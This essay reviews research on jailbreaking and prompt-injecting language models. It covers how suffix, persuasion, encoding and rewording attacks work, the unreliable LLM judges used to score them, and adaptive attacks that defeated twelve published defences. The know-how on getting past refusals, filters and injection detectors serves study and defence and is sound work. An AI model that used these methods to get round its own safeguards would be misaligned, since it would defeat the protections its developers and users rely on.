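The persuasion figures may exaggerate how often the models were deceived. Zhao and colleagues counted a reply as compliant if it contained no standard refusal phrase, without checking whether its content was dangerous. Rewording may have made some requests less harmful, in which case the model assessed them correctly. The team also chose the detector's cut-off between harmful and harmless for convenience, and acknowledges that another might be better.

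Later work has found the same separation in other models. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in some layers in five families of models. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in a whole reply over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. A classifier that read their activations before they had filled in any words gave a median score of 0.998 to harmful requests that the models went on to answer, and 0.008 to harmless requests that they refused. However, a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.917, so the signal probably contains some information about refusal too.

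In the experiment with prewritten openings, the model also represented the requests as harmful. This was inevitable because it read each request before the attacker's words, and later words cannot change earlier activations. With a weaker opening, the model refused only some requests, and was somewhat more likely to refuse those with a strong harmfulness signal. The signal therefore still affected the reply, but a strong opening could override it.

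These findings support a limited version of the common-cause argument. If we treat the refusal signal as a classifier with the labels "refuse" and "comply", a suffix that suppresses it is an adversarial example for that classifier. To the extent that a few directions control refusal, the attacker only has to shift a few weighted sums, much as a spammer does with a linear filter. But persuasion doesn't work this way when it changes how the model represents the request.

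### Pfau's division

Alignment researcher Jacob Pfau thinks the terms "adversarial attack" and "jailbreak" are unhelpful. In *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, he divides attacks by what they exploit. Cognition attacks exploit the model's circuits, the internal computations it uses for ordinary tasks. An attacker who controls a long input can combine these circuits in ways that never occur in normal use. Pfau's examples include optimised suffixes.

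Generalisation attacks exploit situations where training left the model's behaviour unspecified. Suppose a user says that someone will kill him unless he builds a bomb, and asks the model how to build one. Training on ordinary questions and answers does not determine how the model should respond. The model may understand the request, and people could disagree about the right reply.

Pfau points out that this division doesn't match the usual one between attackers who have the model's weights and those who don't. Either kind of attacker might find a gap in the model's training or an odd combination of circuits. Adversarial images seem to include both kinds of failure. Crawford's bugs are flaws in a particular network, so they resemble cognition attacks. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are closer to a gap in training, because the training labels gave the network no reason to prefer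 the patterns that people use.

He expects different remedies to work against the two kinds of attack. More data and exploration should steadily improve how a model generalises, but might not remove its odd combinations of circuits. Rewording or filtering the input should help against many cognition attacks, but not against the request from the man with the bomb threat, because it means the same after rewording.

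Encoded requests are hard to classify. Pfau lists them as cognition attacks, while Wei and colleagues attribute their success to safety training that failed to generalise. Two remedies might work: a program could decode the request before the model reads it, or the developer could add encoded requests to the safety training. Pfau's two categories are more useful for choosing a remedy than for classifying every attack.

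### Attacks that transfer

Many attacks on both classifiers and chatbots also work on models they weren't designed for, which would be unlikely if they depended on accidents in one model's weights. Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks on picture classifiers transfer because different networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data. They tested this by training five network designs on adversarial pictures made for another network, labelled with the wrong classes as before. The other network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

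Adversarial examples can also transfer between large commercial models. Researchers made small changes to a set of pictures to fool Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The same pictures fooled OpenAI's GPT-4V about 45 per cent of the time, according to *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025).

The figures for text are similar. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites success rates of over 45 per cent on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and over 85 per cent on GPT-3.5, for suffixes that a program optimised on two open models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes transfer between language models to similarities in how they represent inputs, which is close to the explanation for pictures.

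Transfer between models is better evidence of a common cause for some attacks than for others. A convincing story should work on many models because they all understand English, and it may work on people too. The transfer of gibberish is stronger evidence, since no reader would expect gibberish to persuade anyone. It suggests that language models, like image classifiers, learn similar patterns that people don't use. But transfer to GPT-3.5 is weaker evidence of this, because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's output.

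### The effect of model size

Some jailbreaks work better on models that understand their input better, which is not what we should expect if all jailbreaks were errors like mislabelled pictures. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation between the size of small models and the average success of attacks on them (+0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1). But larger models tended to be more vulnerable to two attacks that use meaningful text, with correlations of +0.44 and +0.50. The paper's explanation is that larger models are better at understanding and following the attacker's text. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that coded requests were of little use against GPT-3.5, which could seldom read the code.

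There is little evidence on whether larger models are harder to attack. The 2026 comparison of seven models found that attacks succeeded less often on larger ones (a correlation of −0.64). The result was not statistically significant, but with only seven models, it doesn't rule out an effect of size.

A target's size may matter less than its capability relative to the attacker's. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) had language models attack one another and found that the gap between the attacker's and target's scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning predicted how often attacks succeeded. It forecasts that human attackers will succeed less often as models become more capable. In this respect, red teaming seems closer to persuasion than to a search for adversarial pixels, where a simple program like PGD can defeat a far more complicated network.

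### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether writing more steps made two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They did not train the models against the attacks.

Some tests had an unambiguous rule. For example, the researchers gave a model an arithmetic problem and told it to ignore any text between two markers. The attacker could write almost anything between the markers, and succeeded if the model answered 42. In most such tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

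Longer reasoning also helped against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks. But it made little difference when another language model could keep rewording harmful requests, usually succeeding within a few attempts. The attacking model often removed the sign of bad intent, as when it turned a request for help with concealing dangerous plans into a general request to compare privacy technologies. OpenAI's policy may well allow an answer to the new question, but the automatic grader still counted the information as useful for the original purpose. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute the attacker's success to a mismatch between the grader and the policy rather than a weakness in the model. Because the policy was unclear about such requests, longer reasoning could not settle whether to answer them.

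Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was doing. They averaged 11 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between differed little.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same difference between clear and ambiguous rules in open models. When explicitly told to ignore any commands in a document, QwQ-32B resisted about 35 per cent of prompt injections when it could write 100 tokens of reasoning, and about 75 per cent when it could write 16,000. Extra reasoning had little effect on refusals of harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70 per cent of them however long it reasoned.

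Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning can be a disadvantage if the attacker can read it, because each additional token is another chance to reveal something forbidden. This matters more when the attacker wants a secret or harmful instructions than when he wants an agent to do something, since an agent can mention a bad action in its reasoning without taking it.

Reasoning can help a model respond safely to harmful requests when the harm is hard to notice. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines several pieces of information. When the input contained nothing else, the share of safe responses rose from 72 per cent at low reasoning effort to 92 per cent at high effort.

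A model may also reason about the wrong things. *RAPO* (2026) found that a small Qwen model devoted a larger share of its reasoning to safety when it refused than when a jailbreak succeeded. The share fell as the attacks became more complicated. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the decision to refuse or comply is often evident at the start of the reasoning, and that the rest has limited influence. These results are partly correlational, but they suggest why letting a model reason for longer may not produce more refusals.

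With pictures, however, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that a lot of reasoning only reduced the share of pictures designed to fool Bard that an OpenAI model misread from 46 to 39 per cent. They suspected that a model cannot apply a rule to a picture it has already misread. To test this, they used three related models that accept pictures and had different amounts of adversarial training. They showed each model a photograph with an insult written on it, which they had altered using PGD to make the model repeat the insult. In some runs, they also told the model in the prompt to ignore any text in the picture.

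The researchers measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to repeat the insult. For the most robust model, the instruction raised the loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1. For the moderately robust model, the loss barely changed (7.0 and 7.2). The model without adversarial training repeated the insult despite the instruction. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but the researchers found the same pattern in other tests.

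They also retrained the image-processing part of a reasoning model to resist small changes to pictures. Extra reasoning had barely improved the original model's robustness, but it considerably improved the retrained model's. When the original model was given an altered photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, its reasoning stated that there was no snout, and it answered incorrectly. The retrained model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. This retraining would probably not have helped with the question about privacy technologies, because o1 could already read that question without difficulty.

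## How attacks are scored, how defences are tested, and whether the field progresses

The researchers who retrained a model to notice the weevil's snout knew what the photograph showed, so they could easily check whether they had succeeded. OpenAI's researchers had no correct answer to compare against for the question about privacy technologies, so they relied on an automatic grader.

A program can score an attack on a classifier by comparing the classifier's answer with the correct label, but scoring a jailbreak requires a judge. Large tests produce too many replies for people to read, so the judge is usually another language model, and its mistakes affect the result.

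### A judge that is right 95 per cent of the time

Suppose that a tester makes 1,000 attempts to jailbreak a chatbot, and 20 of them truly succeed. The judge catches 90 per cent of these, or 18. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980 replies, or 49. The tester therefore reports 67 successes, of which only 18 are real. (The numbers are invented.)

This judge gives the correct verdict on 949 of the 1,000 replies, so it would look reliable in an ordinary accuracy test. But it more than triples the measured success rate, because failed attacks far outnumber successful ones, and it counts some of the failures as successes.

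Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a general formula for the rate that a tester will report on average:

reported rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it labels as successes. In the example, the reported rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067.

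If a new defence stopped all 20 successful attacks, the judge would still wrongly flag 5 per cent of the replies. The reported rate would fall only from 6.7 to 5 per cent, so a perfect defence would seem to have little effect.

A tester who knew both of the judge's error rates could solve the equation for α and recover the true figure, but those rates can change with the model and the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each give a harmful reply half of the time, and a judge that is right about 80 per cent of the replies from either. If the judge mostly misses harmful replies from the first model and mostly raises false alarms about the second, it could report success rates of 46 per cent for the first and 60 per cent for the second. The second model would then look less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about it.

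Real judges differ in this way. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, scored the same 5.3 million replies with two widely used judges, StrongREJECT and the one that came with HarmBench. The success rates differed by up to 25 per cent for particular attacks and up to 24 per cent for particular models.

### Checking the judges against people

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a team that includes Leo Schwinn attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 requests from HarmBench. StrongREJECT screened the replies, and people then rated 6,642 of those that it had flagged as harmful. They considered only 1,437 of them harmful, so nearly four in five were false alarms. (The paper prints the percentages as 78 harmful and 22 harmless, but its counts fit the reverse, as does its remark that the lowest ratings were the most common.)

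The team then tested four other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Making a judge stricter or more lenient didn't solve the problem. For one judge and one model, the team measured how well the judge's scores separated harmful from harmless replies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

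These figures are for difficult cases, because the team left out every reply that StrongREJECT had rated safe, including most of the plain refusals. The judges would have done better on a full set of replies. But an attack's reported success rate counts only flagged replies, so mistakes about those matter most. People also rated whether the model had tried to comply and ignored whether its information was correct, so a stricter standard would have found even fewer real successes.

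Some attacks benefit more than others from the judge's false alarms. Best-of-N, one of the five, tries a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes, which gives the judge up to 10,000 chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that were really harmful.

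Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. On the 41 requests that judges handled best, accuracy rose to 70 per cent, which is still poor. Some of this rise was inevitable, since the team had chosen those requests by the judges' accuracy.

A simpler remedy is for researchers to check some of the replies by hand. Beyer and colleagues suggest about 100 for each new attack or defence, which takes one person a few hours at most. Tests of prompt injection often avoid the problem because a program can check what the agent did.

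A defender can also get a perfect score by using the tester's judge as a filter. Rando and colleagues describe a defence that runs the judge on every reply and blocks whatever it flags. The remaining replies all pass the judge, however many of them are harmful.

### One attempt or five hundred

If an attack works 1 per cent of the time, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent, of succeeding at least once. A developer can use the average success rate to judge how often a typical attempt will work, but it is much less useful for estimating what a persistent attacker can achieve.

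The average also does not show how the successes are distributed across requests. Suppose a test contains 100 forbidden requests, and each gets a harmful reply 1 per cent of the time. After 500 attempts at each, about 99 will have worked at least once. If instead one request always works and the others never do, the average is still 1 per cent, but more attempts will never produce a harmful reply to any of the other 99.

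Chouldechova and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in two Llama 2 models. An operator can make a language model's choice of tokens more or less random. The average success rate stayed around 20 per cent at most settings. But more randomness gave more requests at least a small chance of working, so more of them succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

"Attack success rate" can mean several things. Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89 per cent of requests, compared with 31 per cent for the optimised suffixes of Zou's team. But they generated 392 replies to each request with their own method and scored the most promising one, while they generated only one reply with the suffix method. Chouldechova and colleagues, who examined the study, compare this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and after three years for the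 other.

They also sent 160 undisguised forbidden requests to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random. For 83 per cent of the requests, their judge classified at least one reply as harmful. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, the best method scored 88 per cent on the same model, and most scored below 60. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but some elaborate jailbreaks may work little better than asking repeatedly.

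The 83 per cent probably includes some false alarms too, because the chance of one grows with each attempt. If a judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, then with 50 attempts per request it would record a failure on 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent, of requests even for a model that never broke a rule.

Some of Chu's requests were also harmless. One asked how adult websites' subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that, of the ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not. Chu's team had presented the high attack success rate in this category as a sign that OpenAI's models were not following the company's policy.

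Even with good requests and a perfect judge, many tests are too small to show modest differences. Most jailbreak test sets contain 100 to 500 requests. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 41.7 to 58.3 per cent. Technical details also affect the measured success rate. When they ran the same suffix attack on the same Llama model with slightly different but reasonable software settings, the rate varied from 71 to 85 per cent. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, reduced it to 47 per cent.

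Large effects can still be clear in small tests. If a defence appears to stop 99 per cent of attacks and a better attack then succeeds 95 per cent of the time, researchers don't need thousands of requests to detect the difference.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Suppose a developer collects 500 known jailbreaks, trains a model to refuse them all and reports an attack success rate of zero. Even with a perfect judge, that result would show only that the model refuses those 500 texts. A real attacker would notice that they no longer work and try something else.

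An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Schwinn and colleagues justify testing with such attacks by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A defence that works only while its design is secret may fail as soon as an employee reveals it or an outsider guesses it.

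An ordinary attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of a few values before the classifier receives the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. PGD will fail even if many small changes within the budget would still fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

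According to Schwinn and colleagues, adaptive attacks got past more than 50 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. The attackers often used standard methods that already existed when the defences came out, so the defenders could have found the weaknesses themselves.

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes a defence from a top computer-security conference whose classifier got 92 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right. When he ran the defenders' own attack on some of the pictures, accuracy rose to 100 per cent. An attack should lower accuracy, so the rise was a clear sign that the test was faulty. Carlini changed one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

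The defenders were probably not dishonest. A person who has spent a year building a defence has little reason to spend another year trying to break it, and a failed attack looks the same whether the defence is strong or the attack is faulty. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier works, because there is essentially one way to attack it, by following gradients. He doesn't think anyone can do this for a language model.

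### Twelve defences tested again

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences for language models with adaptive attacks. For most of the defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. The team used gradients, reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model suggested changes to the text, choosing the method that seemed most likely to work against each defence.

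The defences were of four kinds. The first adds instructions to the model's prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any text from an outside source so that the model keeps following it. The second trains the model on examples of attacks, and the third puts a separate filter before or after the model. The fourth uses a hidden test. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret phrase to repeat and flags the input as suspicious if the model doesn't repeat it.

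The table gives the success rates of the automatic attacks.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | Over 95 |
| Added instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95 |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98 |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100 |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100 |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96 |
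| Separate filter | Protect AI Detector | Over 90 |
| Separate filter | PromptGuard | Over 90 |
| Separate filter | Model Armor | Over 90 |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71 |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | Over 80 |
| Hidden test | MELON | 76, or 95 if the attacker knows the design |

The figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. The attack got past the defence itself every time.

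Older tests, which used a standard set of fixed attacks, had given very different results. Success rates were as low as 1 per cent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the reported rate against MetaSecAlign on the same benchmark was 2 per cent. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, so lenient judging does not explain the difference.

People also attacked some of the defences in the team's contest, which had more than 500 entrants. They found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. None of the fixed attacks worked in the contest's scenarios.

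The results for training on attacks match earlier findings on image classifiers. A network trained to resist a fixed set of altered images usually fails against new ones, so adversarial training generates new attacks throughout the process. All three trained defences instead used attacks that their developers had prepared in advance.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power who, in some tests, could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. They did not try to measure how much effort an attacker needs to break a defence. They justify this approach by the standards of computer security, where a defence is not considered strong if an attacker can break it in a day on a cluster of ordinary chips. Someone choosing a filter for a company's chatbot may reasonably have a lower standard, and the team agrees that filters are useful against unskilled attackers.

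The percentages also can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested each on the tasks that its developers had used. The study included only one proprietary product, Google's Model Armor, so it provides little evidence about the combined safeguards that large companies put around their best models. It does show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is almost no evidence of security, because defences with such rates could still fail almost completely against attacks adapted to them.

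### The argument that the field is stuck

Rando and colleagues conclude from this history that another decade of work, this time on language models, may achieve little. Researchers spent a decade on small changes to pictures and made slow progress, even though that problem has a clear definition and good automatic attacks. The language-model problem is harder to define, solve and measure. If researchers can't tell which defences work, they can't build on the good ones and drop the bad ones.

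They warned in their 2025 paper that this work "may fail to produce meaningful progress". The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, was retitled *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Its abstract is nearly identical, but "may fail" became "may be failing".

Progress on images has been better than this suggests. Carlini mentions in his talk that there are more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples and that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has levelled off, which the leaderboard also shows. But the best classifier on the leaderboard is right about three quarters of the time under attack, while the same kind of attack reduces an undefended network's accuracy almost to zero. That improvement took an enormous amount of work, and the best classifier is still less accurate than a five-year-old.

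It is also unclear whether text is harder to defend than pictures. Carlini concedes that it may be easier, because a picture contains many more numbers than a short text contains words, so an attacker has more to adjust in a picture. He worries that if someone did solve the problem, nobody could confirm it.

The argument about measurement is therefore the stronger part of the case, and the way companies update their models further supports it. After Zou's team published suffixes that worked on commercial chatbots, some companies' models soon resisted them. Schwinn and colleagues point out that outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had become more robust or the companies had merely blocked those attacks. Researchers who want to repeat the experiment may also find that the old model is no longer available.

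Schwinn and colleagues predicted that language-model research would probably not see a series of papers breaking other people's defences, as image research had, because language models are expensive to run and existing attacks were inefficient. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences in a single paper. But several of Nasr's group worked at companies with a lot of computing power, so Schwinn's group may still be right that most academics can't afford such tests.

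Beyer and colleagues, who include several members of Schwinn's group, acknowledge the counterargument that other areas of machine learning have advanced quickly with flawed measurements. Image generators, for example, improved enormously while researchers complained that the standard scores did not match what people saw. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can see that a generated picture is better than last year's, but a weak defence looks the same as a strong one until somebody breaks it.

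### One forbidden word

Rando's and Schwinn's groups both recommend working on narrower problems whose results are easy to check. Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect much more reliably than harm in general. They also suggest training a model to reveal a secret key only when its input contains a hidden phrase. The researchers would know that a successful input exists, so if an attack failed to find one, the attack would be at fault. Companies could supply such models with the same protections as their products.

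Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, used an even simpler rule, which counted an output as unsafe if it contained the word "purple" and safe otherwise. They chose it because a defence has two stages, defining what is unsafe and enforcing that definition. This definition is unambiguous, so any failure must come from the enforcement.

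Existing defences, both those that fine-tune the model and those that process its input, could not reliably enforce even a simple, clear rule. Vague policies therefore can't be the whole explanation for jailbreaks.

A program that blocked every reply containing the word "purple" would pass the test easily. A word search wouldn't work for bomb instructions, which have no single telltale word, but its success here is a reason to check a model's output rather than rely only on its training. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check output with a learned classifier instead of a word search.

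The main objection to narrow problems, which Schwinn and colleagues discuss, is that researchers may solve them and leave the real ones unsolved. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes still failed when someone altered the colours or the weather in a picture. People, rather than automatic attacks, discovered that rewriting a forbidden request in the past tense got past most leading models of the time. A researcher who had worked only on secret keys or slurs would have had no reason to try it.

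The objection is a good argument against using a narrow test to certify a product, but a weaker one against using it to compare methods. If two attacks search for the same secret key with the same computing budget, the one that finds it more often is the better search method, and no judge is needed to check the result. Failing a narrow test is also more informative than passing one. A defence that can't keep a model from writing "purple" is unlikely to keep it from explaining how to make explosives, but a defence that passes the "purple" test may still fail on explosives.

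Schwinn and colleagues promised to review their own arguments a year or more after publication and invited critics to take part. No such review seems to have appeared by October 2026. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which Schwinn also worked on, supports their earlier warning that automatic judges were often little better than guessing.

### The case for progress

Some researchers reply that the problems look harder because the field now works on the ones that matter. Few people needed protection from an image classifier that labelled a panda "gibbon", but an agent that leaks a customer's data because of a sentence in an email is a danger to that customer, even if nobody can define every such attack mathematically. Rando and colleagues accept this as a reason to publish attacks on real systems. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt red teaming that only aims to find examples of bad behaviour,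 because one genuine example shows that a problem exists.

Finding another example may not help much, however, because after 12 defences have failed, a thirteenth failure is less surprising than a defence that worked would be. Sander Schulhoff, one of the organisers of Nasr's contest, has since argued in his essay *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that most people should stop doing offensive red-teaming research.

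A better argument for optimism is that a company can combine several safeguards. Suppose three filters each stop 90 per cent of attacks and make their mistakes independently. Then only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one attack in 1,000, gets past all three. This calculation does not hold for an adaptive attacker, who looks for inputs that all three will miss. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against combined filters.

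But their attackers could keep trying. A company that runs its own model can close an account after 20 blocked attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success (these numbers are also invented), an attacker has about a 2 per cent chance per account and needs about 50 accounts on average. Beyer and colleagues note that a company may also notice someone sending many similar requests, which makes attacks that depend on repetition less practical. Neither measure works once a company has published the model's weights.

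Rando and colleagues worry that layers of safeguards also make a system harder for outsiders to study. If an attack fails, an outsider can't tell which layer stopped it or whether a small change would have worked. They cite other areas of security where obstacles to independent research led to serious breaches. Paid programmes like Anthropic's let outsiders attack the whole system, but the company chooses the conditions.

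Developers also say that newer models are harder to break. The 2025 prompt-injection competition supports this for typical attempts, at least for the best models. But even at the lowest success rate, 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This figure is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent: people learn from their failures, and some are much more skilled than others. Rando and colleagues have this difference between single and repeated attempts in mind when they accept that average robustness may have improved but say that the worst case has barely changed.

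Evidence from 2026 suggests that the cost of a serious attack has risen for some models. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks cheaply for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending far more. Such a difference between leading models would be hard to explain if no defence worked. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak is also a better measure than an average success rate, because it reflects what a persistent attacker can achieve.

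FAR.AI relied on public techniques, however, and skilled attackers may do better, as outside experts did against the intermediate version of Anthropic's classifiers.
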